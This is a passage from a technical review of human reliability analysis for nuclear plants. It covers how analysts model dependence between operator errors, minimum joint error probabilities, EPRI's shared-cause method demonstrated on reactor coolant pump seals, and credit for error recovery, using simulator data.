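The analyst still has to turn the degrees of fit into a conditional error probability. Baraldi and colleagues use a common technique that picks the best-fitting value. For a version of this case with less certain inputs and an ordinary HEP of 0.001, it gives 0.05, THERP's value for low dependence. The technique largely discards the gradation, and the result still jumps when another level becomes the best fit. Averaging THERP's values, weighted by their degrees of fit, would avoid the jumps and give 0.061 for the 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15 above. But that treats the degrees of fit as probabilities, and Baraldi and colleagues caution that the conversion is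 not straightforward.

The expert supplies only 24 of the 100 rules, and an interpolation procedure fills in the rest. Zio and colleagues changed the mathematical shape of categories such as "close" and found that low dependence remained the best fit. The choice of interpolation matters more. Baraldi and colleagues built a Bayesian network from the same 24 rules but filled in the rest by another method, and the estimated dependence was one level higher, moderate instead of low.

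The treatment of uncertainty can also change the answer. In another test, the tasks are eight hours apart and the analyst knows only that each of the other three inputs lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The fuzzy system's result fits low, moderate and high dependence equally well, while a network that copies its rules favours low and moderate. A cautious analyst would therefore choose high dependence when using the fuzzy system, which gives a conditional error probability of about 0.5, but moderate dependence when using the network, which gives about 0.14. The network's result is narrower partly because it assumes every value in the range is equally likely, which the analyst did not specify.

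### Evidence theory

Evidence theory lets an analyst assign belief to a group of dependence levels, such as "low or moderate", and leave some belief unassigned. *Dependence Assessment in Human Reliability Analysis Using Evidence Theory and AHP* (Su, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2015) combines evidence theory with a method for weighting the factors that influence dependence.

*Evidential Analytic Hierarchy Process Dependence Assessment Methodology in Human Reliability Analysis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) changed the rule for combining several analysts' judgements. The new rule gave a conditional error probability of 0.207, compared with 0.109 from the earlier method. Chen and colleagues prefer the higher figure because it is more cautious, but concede that they cannot prove it is more accurate without real-world data.

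In the example, 26% of the belief remains unassigned, and the method divides it equally among the five levels, including complete dependence. This share contributes about 0.09 of the estimated error probability of 0.207, so over 40% of the estimate comes from the analysts' uncertainty rather than their beliefs about the tasks.

*Dependence assessment in human reliability analysis under uncertain and dynamic situations* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes a fault in an earlier variant. The conditional error probability rose from 0.116 for tasks 5 minutes apart to 0.127 for tasks 30 minutes apart, because the analyst had judged the performers to be mostly dissimilar and the method gave that judgement less weight as the time between tasks grew. In the paper's proposed version, the probability falls from 0.236 to 0.069.

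### What the alternatives add

The main advantage of a Bayesian network is that it connects the joint HEP to something the plant can change. In the shared procedure example, suppose better reviews cut the chance of a bad procedure from 5% to 1%. Both actions would then fail together about once in 2,350 attempts instead of once in 500. An analyst who applied THERP's moderate level before and after the change would see the joint HEP fall by only about half, because the fixed level keeps the errors as strongly linked as before.

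Fuzzy and evidence-theory methods offer less because, although they let analysts record their judgements and how uncertain they are, they still describe how similar two actions are rather than what would make both fail. They also still rely on THERP's numbers. Hamza points out in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that the evidence-theory formula is just a weighted sum of THERP's equations.

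A network avoids those equations but needs many more numbers. A failure mode with two influencing factors, each with two states, needs four conditional probabilities, and one with ten such factors needs 1,024. Hamza notes that many of these probabilities can come only from experts, and that the effect of such factors on failure is poorly understood. Replacing a single expert estimate with a table of them makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but not necessarily more accurate. In the procedure example, changing one entry from 5% to 50% raised the degree of dependence from almost zero to nearly THERP's high level.

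A network is therefore most useful when the analyst can name a specific shared cause and has some basis for estimating how common and how harmful it is. If the only shared factors are vague ones such as stress, the network's extra precision is mostly false.

### Why analysts still use THERP's equations

Paglioni and Groth (2024), in *Dependency Idioms for Quantitative Human Reliability Analysis*, observe that the field has relied on key parts of THERP for nearly 60 years and that its treatment of dependence has barely changed. One reason is convenience, since an analyst needs only a human error probability and a dependence level, can do the arithmetic by hand, and can put the result straight into a plant's risk model. Hamza warns that Bayesian methods lack an efficient way to set aside unimportant events, so analysts may avoid these methods because of the work needed to examine every event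 in detail.

Fuzzy methods face a different kind of resistance. According to Baraldi and colleagues, risk analysts and regulators are used to working with probabilities, doubt that the alternatives have an empirical foundation, and find the mathematics hard to follow.

The alternatives also lack evidence that they predict errors better. Baraldi and colleagues say they cannot determine which of their two systems is best without data to validate the results. In *A fuzzy set-based approach for modeling dependence among human errors*, Zio and Baraldi (2009) tested their system on a working model without gathering expert judgements. THERP's values also rest on judgement, and the 2026 attempt to re-estimate them had too few failures to show whether they are accurate. But a plant with an accepted model has little reason to rebuild it around different untested numbers.

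Mosleh, Ramos and colleagues (2024) take a more gradual approach in *Extending PRA and HRA legacy methods and tools with a cause-based model*. Their project, with collaborators from EPRI and Idaho National Laboratory, aims to add a model of shared causes to the tools analysts already use.

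## Minimum joint error probabilities and EPRI's 2025 shared-cause method

Even after an adjustment for dependence, the joint HEP of a long cutset can be implausibly small. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) gives an example from a boiling-water reactor, in which the crew fails at four tasks between 10 minutes and 6 hours after the initial fault. They fail to control the water level with high-pressure pumps, to lower the pressure so that other pumps can take over, to restore cooling to a room of electrical switchgear, and to connect a portable generator to a battery charger. If each task had an HEP of 0.001 and the failures were independent, the crew would fail all four in one such accident in a trillion. With THERP's low dependence between each failure and the next, the figure is still only one in 7.6 million.

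These calculations cover only the causes of failure that the analyst thought of. A crew might also fail because the supervisor collapses, two operators fight, or the procedures contain an error nobody has noticed. Such events are rare, but surely more likely than one in a trillion. Many analysts therefore set a floor, a minimum value for any joint HEP.

### From a suggestion to a limit

The best-known minimum comes from NUREG-1792, a guide to good practice that the NRC published in 2005. NRC staff suggested that the joint probability of all the human failures in a cutset should not be below about 1 in 100,000 "unless otherwise justified". They reasoned that shared causes that analysts don't usually model, such as a heart attack, are hard to rule out.

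EPRI thinks the NRC may have meant this figure as a trigger for further review. An analyst who calculated a joint HEP of one in a billion would look again for an overlooked link between the failures, but could keep the low number if there was none to be found. The words "unless otherwise justified" support this reading. In practice, people often treated the figure as an absolute limit. Read strictly, it would apply even to failures that the analyst had judged independent.

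This affected how the NRC graded plants. It colours its inspection findings green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing safety significance. A floor of one in 100,000 moved some findings from green, meaning very low risk, to white. The problem was greatest for events at reactors that were already shut down, where safety usually depends on operators and an operator may have caused the event.

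EPRI also surveyed American utilities and found no common practice. Of seven responses, three reported no floor for combinations of failures. The others used floors between one in 100,000 and one in 2 million, often with a lower value when the crew had more time. One plant used one in 100,000 for two failures but one in a million for three or four. Lowering the floor for additional failures is hard to reconcile with the reason for having one, because a disabled crew will fail at four tasks as surely as at two. It also lets an analyst reach a lower probability by splitting one action into several.

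### The published values and their basis

Some minimum probabilities apply to a whole cutset and others to a single action. MERMOS, a method from the French utility EDF, adds a small residual probability to each action's HEP to represent failure scenarios that nobody can foresee.

| Source | What the value applies to | Value | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, 2005 | All human failures in a cutset | 1 in 100,000 | Shared causes that analysts don't model, such as a heart attack |
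| SPAR-H guidance, 2011 | A single HEP | 1 in 100,000 | Cardiac death rate, and the NRC's floor for cutsets |
| MERMOS | A single action | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Scenarios that nobody can envisage |
| EPRI, 2010 | A single simple action | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Somewhat below typical equipment failure rates, and lower in better conditions |
| EPRI, 2010 | Several actions with low dependence | 1 in 100,000 | Matches the value for one complex function in ideal conditions |
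| EPRI, 2010 | Several actions with very low dependence | 1 in a million | The combination seems very unlikely |

The heart-attack argument only weakly supports the number it is used to justify. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Evidence of Minimum Human Error Probability for a Single Emergency Event*, report that the SPAR-H guidance assumes a cardiac death rate of one in a million per hour for men in their 40s and 50s. At that rate, the probability of death takes ten hours to reach one in 100,000. The rate also implies that nearly 1% of such men die this way each year, which looks several times too high. Kim and colleagues also point out that other operators in the control room could often take over.

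EPRI's value of one in 10,000 has a different basis. EPRI set it just below the failure rate of typical equipment so that a hypothetical human error would not dominate the results. This aim is sensible for a model, but it is not evidence of how often people fail.

For actions that serve different safety functions, EPRI has two floors on joint error probability. The floor is ten times lower if an alarm alerts the crew that the second action is needed. EPRI applies no floor if the actions serve different functions, are well separated in time and have a successful action between them.

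EPRI concedes that the limits proposed for single actions reflect their authors' expectations and that "none is grounded on objective evidence". Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, say that the joint floors of one in 100,000 and one in a million have no particular technical basis either. Analysts have used both in the past, and both happen to match common thresholds for regulatory decisions.

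### Why analysts want a floor

A floor on joint error probability guards against analysts' mistakes as well as operators'. It can keep a dangerous cutset in the results even if the analyst has wrongly treated its failures as independent. Presley and colleagues add that the quality of dependence analyses varies widely between plants, so reviewers have reason to distrust very low probabilities.

There is also good evidence that accidents involve factors that risk models leave out. A review of 35 operating events at nuclear plants found that most involved 6 to 12 small failures, none significant alone. Faults present before the event, such as poor maintenance, outnumbered errors made during it by about four to one. In one event, a worker bumped a circuit breaker and cut power to some instruments.

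A typical risk model leaves out most of this. It assumes that the procedures are right and that operators trust them, and it treats a valve as either working or completely failed. It also leaves out equipment failures that don't affect the accident directly but can distract the crew. These distractions can build up until the crew can't keep up with them.

### What a floor distorts

The calculation can count the same unknown cause many times. Suppose an accident leads to core damage if the crew fails at actions A, B and C, or at A, B and D. If each combination is assigned a minimum probability of one in 100,000, the total is two in 100,000. But if that minimum represents a single heart attack that would make the crew fail in both cases, the total should be one in 100,000. With 100 such combinations, the total could be nearly 100 times too high.

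A floor can also hide differences in safety. Presley and colleagues give the example of one scenario with two or three chances to recover and another with four or five. If both joint HEPs fall below the floor, the model treats the crew as equally likely to fail in either scenario. If the plant then adds an alarm that cuts one of the joint HEPs from one in 10 million to one in 100 million, the model will show no benefit, because the floor raises both values to one in 100,000. The floor also doesn't help the plant find a better improvement, since it doesn't identify a cause that the plant could remove.

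These problems matter most at the safest plants. According to EPRI, some European plants have so many backup systems that minimum joint error probabilities and shared equipment failures are likely to be the largest contributors to their estimated risk. Much of the risk estimate would then depend on an arbitrary minimum.

The calculation can also take much longer, even when the total risk hardly changes. A likely reason is that the floor raises many combinations above the cutoff, so the software no longer discards them.

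Presley and colleagues would leave the floor out of the plant's main model and use it to test particular decisions. The analyst first calculates the risk without a floor, then repeats the calculation with a floor of one in 100,000 or one in a million. If the decision stays the same, the analyst records the result and stops. If it changes, the analyst identifies the scenarios responsible and describes what the crew would see and do in each, so that decision-makers can judge whether the low joint HEP is believable. This is close to the trigger the NRC may have intended, and it avoids most of the harm floors cause. But it works only if the original search for combinations was thorough, because a floor can't raise the probability of a combination that nobody identified.

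### An attempt to derive a floor from data

Kim and colleagues tried to estimate a minimum error probability for single actions by counting harmful operations that the procedure did not call for, a type of error that most methods ignore. They found two in 107 simulated emergencies with licensed crews, which lasted about 39 hours in total. One operator wrongly stopped a safety-injection pump, and another opened a valve connected to a damaged steam generator.

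They fitted a statistical model and estimated an ordinary rate of 0.00044 harmful operations per minute. The rate was about 26 times higher when an inexperienced crew faced conflicting goals. They multiplied the ordinary rate by the chance that nobody would correct the error, using THERP's levels for most of the checks. For a crew with more than eight hours to spare, the checks were a review by the operators (with a 0.5 chance of failing to correct the error), monitoring by the technical adviser (0.05) and a check by the next shift (0.034). For a task that takes 30 minutes, the probability of an uncorrected harmful operation is about one in 88,000, close to the usual minimum.

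That agreement depends on the time available. If we multiply their other published rates by the same 30 minutes, the floor is much higher.

| Spare time | Minimum HEP for a 30-minute task |
|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 1 in 76 |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 1 in 300 |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 1 in 1,100 |
| 30 minutes to 8 hours | 1 in 3,000 |
| Over 8 hours | 1 in 88,000 |

The study also has very few data. The ordinary rate is one error in about 2,270 minutes, so it appears to rest on a single event. The 95% confidence interval for such a rate runs from one error in 90,000 minutes to one in 400. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data are too sparse for firm conclusions and that THERP's dependence rules have too little empirical support. They also assume that any harmful operation makes the whole action fail, which may not be true. Their study shows how one might measure a floor, but it doesn't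 confirm the figure of one in 100,000.

### Common causes in equipment

Engineers have a similar problem with machines. If two identical pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, independence implies that both fail once in a million. But a maintenance team might put the wrong oil in both. Risk analysts call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to model it is with a beta factor, β. This is the fraction of a pump's failures that come from causes that disable all the similar pumps together. If each pump fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is approximately:

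βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, both pumps fail together about once in 9,900 demands. Adding a third pump barely helps because the wrong oil would disable it too. All three fail together about once in 10,000 demands.

For a pair of rare failures, β has almost the same effect as THERP's degree of dependence, a. The two models differ for three or more failures. With a = 0.1, THERP's rule multiplies the probability by about 0.1 again for the third failure, giving one in 98,000 for all three. The beta-factor model is closer to what happened at Three Mile Island, where one mistaken belief spoiled several actions.

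Analysts add common causes to a plant model's fault trees, which trace the failure of a system back to the failures of its parts. An OR gate passes on a failure if any of its inputs occurs. Let A and B be the independent failures of two pumps and S the shared cause. The analyst puts S beside A under one OR gate and beside B under another. Both pumps fail if A and B both occur, or if S occurs. The software treats S as the same event in both places and counts it once.

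### How EPRI's method works

EPRI argued in 2010 that analysts should base human dependence on the mechanism of failure, as they do for equipment. In November 2025, it published the final version of a method that does this. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method works.

One aim was to reduce the labour of the existing process. Ulrich, Boring and colleagues (2023) explain in *Solutions for Enhanced Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools and Methodologies* that analysts usually assess dependence when the plant model is almost finished. The analysts go through every combination of human failures found in the cutset search, and software then substitutes the joint HEPs into the results. There can be tens of thousands of combinations, and even a small change to the plant model can mean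 repeating the work.

In EPRI's new method, the analyst starts with the plant's functions instead of its cutsets. The analyst groups actions that serve the same safety function, such as removing heat from the reactor, and can find these groups by working down from the event trees or up from a list of operator actions. Actions that keep a support system running, such as the service water that cools other equipment, form further groups because they often share procedures.

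The analyst then writes a narrative for each group, explaining how one failure of understanding could cause all the actions in the group to fail. If the narratives for two groups overlap, the analyst may need to merge the groups or move actions between them, because the method treats separate groups as independent. Different goals, a change of crew or a success between the actions are reasons to keep groups separate. A good narrative also points to possible remedies, such as better training or a clearer procedure, which a minimum joint error probability cannot do.

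Next, the analyst estimates the probability of the shared failure. An action's HEP usually has a cognitive part, for failing to recognise or decide what to do, and an execution part, for errors in doing it. If the cognitive parts within a group are similar, roughly within a factor of ten, the analyst can use the lowest as the estimate. The actions can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, so this assumes complete dependence, meaning that whenever the crew misjudges the most reliable action, they misjudge all the others too.

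If the values are too different, the analyst treats the shared failure as a single action and estimates it with the same method used for the individual HEPs. The analyst then considers whether one missed alarm, misleading instrument or misread instruction could make every action in the group fail.

When the answer is no and the calculated probability is negligible, EPRI adds the possibility that the crew has the wrong priorities and is busy with an unrelated problem. The recommended probability is 5E-05 (one in 20,000) if the crew has more than an hour to recover, and 5E-04 (one in 2,000) if it has less.

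Both numbers come from the earlier floors. Thornsbury and colleagues start from the value of one in 100,000 in EPRI's 2010 guidance and multiply it by five because it is so uncertain. Analysts generally assume that extra staff cut the chance of failure tenfold, but those staff may not have arrived within the first hour, so for that period the method removes the credit by multiplying by ten. Each step is reasonable, but the starting value was a judgement.

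Finally, the analyst places the shared failure beside each individual failure in the group under an OR gate, as with the pumps that had the wrong oil. A separate event for unknown causes replaces the old floor. The analyst places this event beside almost all the human failures that can follow an initial fault, including those in different groups. Because it is the same event everywhere, the software counts it only once. In the earlier example, with a value of one in 100,000, it would add one in 100,000 to the total for the two combinations (A, B and C, or A, B and D), instead of two in 100,000.

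This solves the double counting, although someone still has to choose the value. Actions that EPRI would have exempted from a floor in 2010 because they were independent can now also fail together from an unknown cause. That seems right, since a disabled crew could fail at actions that have nothing else in common.

### Seven actions that protect the pump seals

Thornsbury and colleagues demonstrate the method on the seals of a pressurized-water reactor's main coolant pumps. The seals stop reactor water from leaking out around the pump shafts. If the seals lose cooling, operators must restore it or stop the pumps before the seals are damaged.

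The analysts sorted the plant's operator actions into 27 categories and found seven that belonged in the group.

| Action | Time window | Cognitive part of the HEP | Total HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the coolant pumps (late) | 30 minutes | 0.00014 | 0.00057 |
| Start a cooling-tower fan | 30 minutes | 0.00044 | 0.00093 |
| Stop the coolant pumps (early) | 16 minutes | 0.0014 | 0.0018 |
| Start a standby cooling-water pump | 13 minutes | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
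| Start another charging pump | 10 minutes | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Switch the charging pumps to another tank | 10 minutes | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Open a backup charging path | 10 minutes | 0.027 | 0.035 |

(The charging pumps supply water to the seals.)

The analysts had to use judgement in choosing the actions. The fan is only indirectly connected with the seals, and its time window matches theirs by coincidence, but they included it because no other group suited it better. They excluded an action that helps prevent the initial fault, because the automatic reactor shutdown that follows the fault should reset the operators' mindset.

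If one cutset contained all seven failures and they were independent, their joint human error probability would be about one in 7 quadrillion. The analysts wanted a believable figure instead, so they first compared the cognitive parts of the seven probabilities. The highest was almost 200 times the lowest, so they used the more detailed approach.

They found no instrument or procedure step that all seven actions relied on. Several alarms would draw attention to the seals, and the plant had operated for over 30 years with well-designed controls and established communication rules. Lack of time also seemed unimportant, because the crew had an average of 17 minutes and needed only a minute or two to decide. The calculated probability was therefore negligible, and they used the default value for wrong priorities, 0.0005.

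Thornsbury and colleagues also tried the simpler approach, which gives 0.00014. They argued that this might be acceptable after all, because a crew that skipped the step for stopping the pumps would probably be concentrating on something else, but they left the choice open. Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues (2026) chose 0.0005 in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology*.

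The final probability therefore depends little on the details of this plant. Any other group with less than an hour to recover and no identifiable shared cause would also receive 0.0005. This makes the result similar to the minimum probabilities it was meant to improve on, though the narrative still gives the plant something specific to train for.

Using one figure for the whole group also implies very different degrees of dependence for different pairs of actions. The table below keeps the published individual HEPs and adds the shared failure.

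| Both actions fail | If independent | EPRI's method | THERP, high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the fan, then stopping the pumps late | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,150 |
| Two of the 10-minute actions | 1 in 820 | 1 in 580 | 1 in 55 |

EPRI's method gives nearly the same answer as high dependence for the first pair, and nearly the same as independence for the second. Gunter and colleagues also note that THERP's joint HEPs for this group could range from 0.000465 to 0.017, depending on the actions, whereas their method gives 0.0005.

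The low result for the 10-minute actions is doubtful. Thornsbury and colleagues attribute these actions' high HEPs to the short time available, and a crew slow enough to miss one deadline might well miss another. If an accident required two of the actions, and only a tenth of the cognitive failures came from crews slow enough to miss both deadlines, both actions would fail at least once in 370 times. This possible shared cause is not visible in the average window of 17 minutes.

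The estimated chance that wrong priorities defeat all seven actions is 0.0005, but the cognitive part of the HEP for stopping the pumps late, the group's most reliable action, is only 0.00014. These figures are inconsistent, because a crew can't misjudge all seven actions more often than they misjudge any one of them. The original HEP left out wrong priorities, so adding the shared failure also corrects an individual estimate that was too low.

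When making that correction, the analyst needs to keep the cognitive failures that the whole group doesn't share. Gunter and colleagues split each human failure into an independent part, a part with known shared causes and a part with unknown ones. They give errors in carrying out the action as an example of the independent part. For a 10-minute action, counting only those errors and the shared failure would cut the total HEP from 0.035 to less than 0.01, because it would leave out the remaining cognitive failures.

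The analogy to equipment is looser here. A beta factor applies the same fraction to every pump because the pumps are alike, but EPRI's method estimates the shared probability directly and defines no beta factor. The 0.0005 is 88% of the published HEP for stopping the pumps late, but only 1.4% of the HEP for opening the backup charging path.

Crews can endanger pump seals by setting the wrong priorities. Thornsbury and colleagues cite a fire at the H.B. Robinson plant, where the crew neglected seal cooling because they were focused on the fire. To estimate a probability from that case, an analyst would need to know how many other crews faced a similar loss of cooling. If far fewer than 2,000 did, the case would suggest that 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) is too low.

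### The 2026 peer review

EPRI's method went through peer review in spring 2026. Thornsbury and colleagues date the review to April, but Gunter and colleagues date it to March and its final report to 17 July. The reviewers found no fundamental flaw and judged that the method applies to all types of hazard and all plant operating modes. But they made 11 findings and asked for more documentation of its technical basis, especially of how analysts identify the groups. They also wanted more testing and guidance for earthquakes and other external hazards, where analysts often multiply ordinary HEPs to allow for the harsher conditions.

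In July, EPRI's register of methods, *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, listed the findings as still "being closed". EPRI had already tried the method on one full plant model and parts of others, with experienced and inexperienced analysts. Two utilities are running further trials in 2026 and plan to have their results reviewed in 2027. These trials can test whether the method saves work and whether analysts form similar groups, but not whether crews lose track of their priorities once in 2,000 emergencies.

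## Credit for recovery in nuclear risk assessments

Credit for recovery lowers the estimated chance that a crew will fail, whereas dependence raises it. Analysts give this credit by multiplying the probability of the original error by the non-recovery probability. In *P-203*, a training course for the NRC, Boring and Gertman (2016) do this for single steps, not for whole accident sequences.

Bell and Swain do the same for a coolant leak in which operators must respond when the water in a storage tank falls to six feet. The probability that one operator forgets to respond is 0.02, and the probability that a second fails to notice is 0.51, so the probability that both fail is 0.0102. A low-level alarm gives them another chance. Bell and Swain assume that ten alarms are active by then and that the crew would miss any one of them 5% of the time, which lowers the probability of failure to 0.00051.

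The alarm has a much smaller effect on the task as a whole. It lowers the chance of a failure somewhere in the task only from 8.2% to 7.3%, because most of the remaining risk comes from errors that the tank alarm can't reveal, such as misreading a pressure chart.

### What recovery requires

Recovery from an error requires a cue that something is wrong, enough time after the cue to think and act, and a person who is free to do so. The error must also be reversible.

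*Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) describes simulator runs in which three licensed operators each forgot to start the feedwater pumps. Two noticed when they checked the water levels in the steam generators, and the third while working through the procedure. They corrected the mistake between 37 seconds and five minutes after making it. In another scenario, six of 15 licensed operators handled the power or temperature so badly that the reactor shut down automatically. They presumably knew at once that something had gone wrong, but they could no longer correct the mistake.

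### THERP's values for a checker

The final edition of Swain and Guttmann's handbook estimates how often a checker misses an error that someone else has made.

| Type of check | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check, using a written list or procedure | 0.1 |
| Routine check, without written material | 0.2 |
| One-off check, with something to put the checker on the alert | 0.05 |
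| Check that requires active work, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |
| Check of equipment whose state affects the checker's own safety | 0.001 |
| Routine check by the other member of a two-person team, or by a second checker | 0.5 |

These figures are for normal operation, and the handbook gives each an uncertainty range of a factor of five in both directions. The 0.1 for a routine check with a list, for example, has a range of 0.02 to 0.5. Each figure is the probability that a checker misses an error another person has made, so it should already include the dependence between the two people.

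A second checker gets much less credit than the first, and a third gets none. If the original error has a probability of 0.01, one checker with a list reduces the probability of an uncorrected error to 0.001, and a second reduces it to 0.0005. Treating the second checker as equally good and independent would give 0.0001. The lower credit makes sense because someone who knows that a colleague has already checked the work has less reason to expect an error.

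Analysts don't always use this much detail. ASEP, Swain's later simplification of THERP, leaves out some recoveries and uses a non-recovery probability of 0.1, according to Boring and Gertman.

### EPRI's table of errors and reviewers

In the cause-based method that EPRI published in 1992, the analyst considers eight ways a crew could fail to understand what to do. Each has its own decision tree and probability. The analyst then asks who might catch the error, such as specialists in an emergency response facility, a separate centre that supports the control room during an accident.

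*Improved Guidance for the Application of Recovery Factors for Human Reliability Analysis* (Presley, Grobbelaar and Gunter, 2016) sets out the credit permitted for recovery. In the table below, a number is a fixed non-recovery probability, "Time" means that the time left for recovery determines the level of dependence, and a dash means no credit.

| How the crew fails | Self-review | Extra crew | Technical adviser | Shift change | Emergency facility |
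|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information is not available | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crew does not attend to the information | Time | – | Time | Time | Time |
| Crew misreads or miscommunicates it | – | – | Time | Time | Time |
| Information is misleading | – | 0.5 | Time | Time | 0.1 |
| Crew skips a procedure step (most cases) | Time | 0.5 | – | Time | Time |
| Crew skips a step (the most error-prone case) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Time | Time | Time |
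| Crew misinterprets an instruction | – | 0.5 | Time | Time | Time |
| Crew misinterprets the decision logic | – | 0.5 | Time | Time | Time |
| Crew deliberately departs from the procedure | – | Time | Time | – | – |

Operators get credit for catching their own errors only when they overlooked something or skipped a step, not when they misunderstood something. This agrees with Woods's finding that crews did not catch their own misdiagnoses.

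The row for misleading information is less convincing. It gives the emergency facility its strongest fixed credit, a non-recovery probability of 0.1. But the facility's staff monitor the plant through computers and talk to the control room, so they may receive the same false reading and the crew's explanation of it. At Three Mile Island, a supervisor arriving for the next shift is usually said to have suspected the open valve, but the head of technical support, who had come in much earlier, did not identify the leak.

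Each reviewer must also meet conditions of their own:

- Self-review needs a second cue, such as an alarm or a later procedure step that sends the reader back to the earlier decision.
- Extra crew means people beyond the plant's minimum staffing, or operators from a second reactor that shares the control room.
- The technical adviser must have reached the control room, and the cue must be something the adviser is expected to monitor. Advisers watch the state of the plant and do not follow the procedure line by line.
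- A shift change must come after the original cue and leave enough time to act before core damage. Few accidents that start at full power last long enough.
- The emergency facility must be required by the plant's emergency plan and already operating, which generally takes about 60 minutes. Its staff won't know that the crew skipped a step, but they should notice a falling water level.

EPRI developed this guidance because the original instructions were vague. Analysts had interpreted them so differently that error probabilities for similar actions could vary between plants by orders of magnitude.

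### An example under low and high dependence

Suppose a crew skips a procedure step with a probability of 0.01, which is one of the values in EPRI's tree for skipped steps. The crew has 75 minutes before the core is damaged and needs 5 minutes to decide what to do and 10 minutes to do it. A later step prompts the procedure reader to look again after 20 minutes. The time left for recovery is:

75 − 20 − 5 − 10 = 40 minutes

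In the time bands used by Presley and colleagues, 40 minutes means low dependence. If we assume the second look would also fail once in 100 times on its own, THERP's equation gives a non-recovery probability of 0.0595. The probability of an unrecovered failure is then 0.01 × 0.0595, or about one in 1,700.

If the prompt comes after 50 minutes, only 10 minutes are left and the dependence is high. The non-recovery probability is then 0.505 and the final value is about one in 200. The table shows the result for every time band.

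| Time left for recovery | Dependence | Non-recovery probability | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Complete | 1 | 0.01 |
| Under 15 minutes | High | 0.505 | 0.00505 |
| 15 to 30 minutes | Moderate | 0.151 | 0.00151 |
| 30 to 60 minutes | Low | 0.0595 | 0.000595 |
| Over 60 minutes | Zero | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The emergency facility gets no credit in this example because, if it opens after 60 minutes, the crew has exactly the 15 minutes it needs.

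The last row of the table is the hardest to accept because it treats a review with more than an hour to spare as fully independent of the original error, even when the person who made the error does the review. More time helps someone who has merely overlooked a step, if the second cue is good. But it helps much less if the reviewer relies on the same wrong information, as the crew did at Three Mile Island.

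The analyst also has to apply the credit to the right failure. Suppose the same crew could misinterpret an instruction with a probability of 0.003, and no self-review credit applies to that error. With 40 minutes for recovery, the total failure probability is 0.0006 + 0.003, or 0.0036. If the analyst applied the self-review credit to the combined probability of 0.013, the result would be 0.0008, less than a quarter of the correct figure.

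### How analysts can count a recovery twice

EPRI's tree for information that the crew doesn't attend to already allows for alarms. In the trees that Boring and Gertman reproduce, an alarm cuts the probability of this failure by a factor of 20, for example from 0.015 to 0.00075. If the analyst then treats the same alarm as the second cue for self-review, at low dependence, the probability falls to about 0.00004. This counts one alarm twice, so that it appears to prevent all but one in 400 of the original failures.

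An analyst can also credit the same person's recovery twice. Bell and Swain note that having more than one operator in the control room is a form of recovery. In their example, the second operator catches about half of the first operator's errors, and they include this when they assess dependence. If an analyst later added a two-person check with a non-recovery probability of 0.5, the second operator would appear to catch three-quarters of the errors instead of half.

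Treating several reviewers as independent can distort the estimate more. Suppose the skipped step has a probability of 0.01, and self-review, the next shift and the emergency facility could each correct it at low dependence. Multiplying 0.01 by all three non-recovery probabilities gives a final probability of about one in 475,000. But if one in ten of these skips has a cause that would also mislead every reviewer, such as a false reading that makes the step look unnecessary, the final probability can't be below one in 1,000, regardless of the number of reviewers.

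The low-dependence equation does not prevent this. It links each reviewer to the original error but not to the other reviewers, so it does not account for the growing evidence of a shared cause as successive reviewers miss the error. THERP's rule had the same problem with a crew that had made a wrong diagnosis.

Boring and Gertman's general rule is to credit only the single most certain recovery, especially when the crew has less than an hour. They say crediting more than one may be justifiable when the crew has several hours. Under the single-recovery rule, the estimated probability for the skipped step stays at about one in 1,700. That is still too low if one case in ten misleads everybody, but by less than a factor of two instead of several hundred.

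Adding recovery after the first calculation can encourage analysts to give it too much credit. Bell and Swain advise leaving recovery out at first, since this can only overstate the risk, and adding it later for the sequences that look important. If five recoveries are possible, the analyst might model two and stop if the sequence is no longer important. This saves effort, but the analyst has little reason to check whether those two recoveries are related once the estimated risk is low enough.

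### How often crews corrected errors in simulators

Park and colleagues used data from HuREX, a Korean project that collects errors from the training records of licensed crews. The crews worked in full-scale simulators of older control rooms with conventional panels and newer digital ones, where each operator has a workstation and the crew shares a large display. The data from the digital control rooms come from 165 training runs between 2017 and 2019.

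| Activity | Analogue: errors | Analogue: corrected | Analogue: non-recovery | Digital: errors | Digital: corrected | Digital: non-recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reporting information | 17 | 6 | 65% | 27 | 15 | 44% |
| Interpreting the situation | 8 | 2 | 75% | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Planning and giving instructions | 83 | 23 | 72% | 146 | 40 | 73% |
| Carrying out actions | 20 | 9 | 55% | 77 | 10 | 87% |
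| All | 128 | 40 | 69% | 251 | 65 | 74% |

The totals are sums of the published counts. The data do not separate corrections by the operator who made the error from corrections by a colleague. Even counting both, the crews left roughly seven in ten errors uncorrected.

Park and colleagues suggest that the shared display makes it easier to correct mistakes in gathering information, while the extra work of finding the right screen makes it harder to correct mistakes in carrying out actions. The evidence is stronger for the difference in correcting action mistakes. If the errors were independent, a gap as large as the one between 9 out of 20 and 10 out of 77 would arise by chance about once in 300 comparisons. The difference for gathering information could easily be chance. The figures for interpreting the situation differ in the same direction as those in Woods's study, but they include only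 nine errors.

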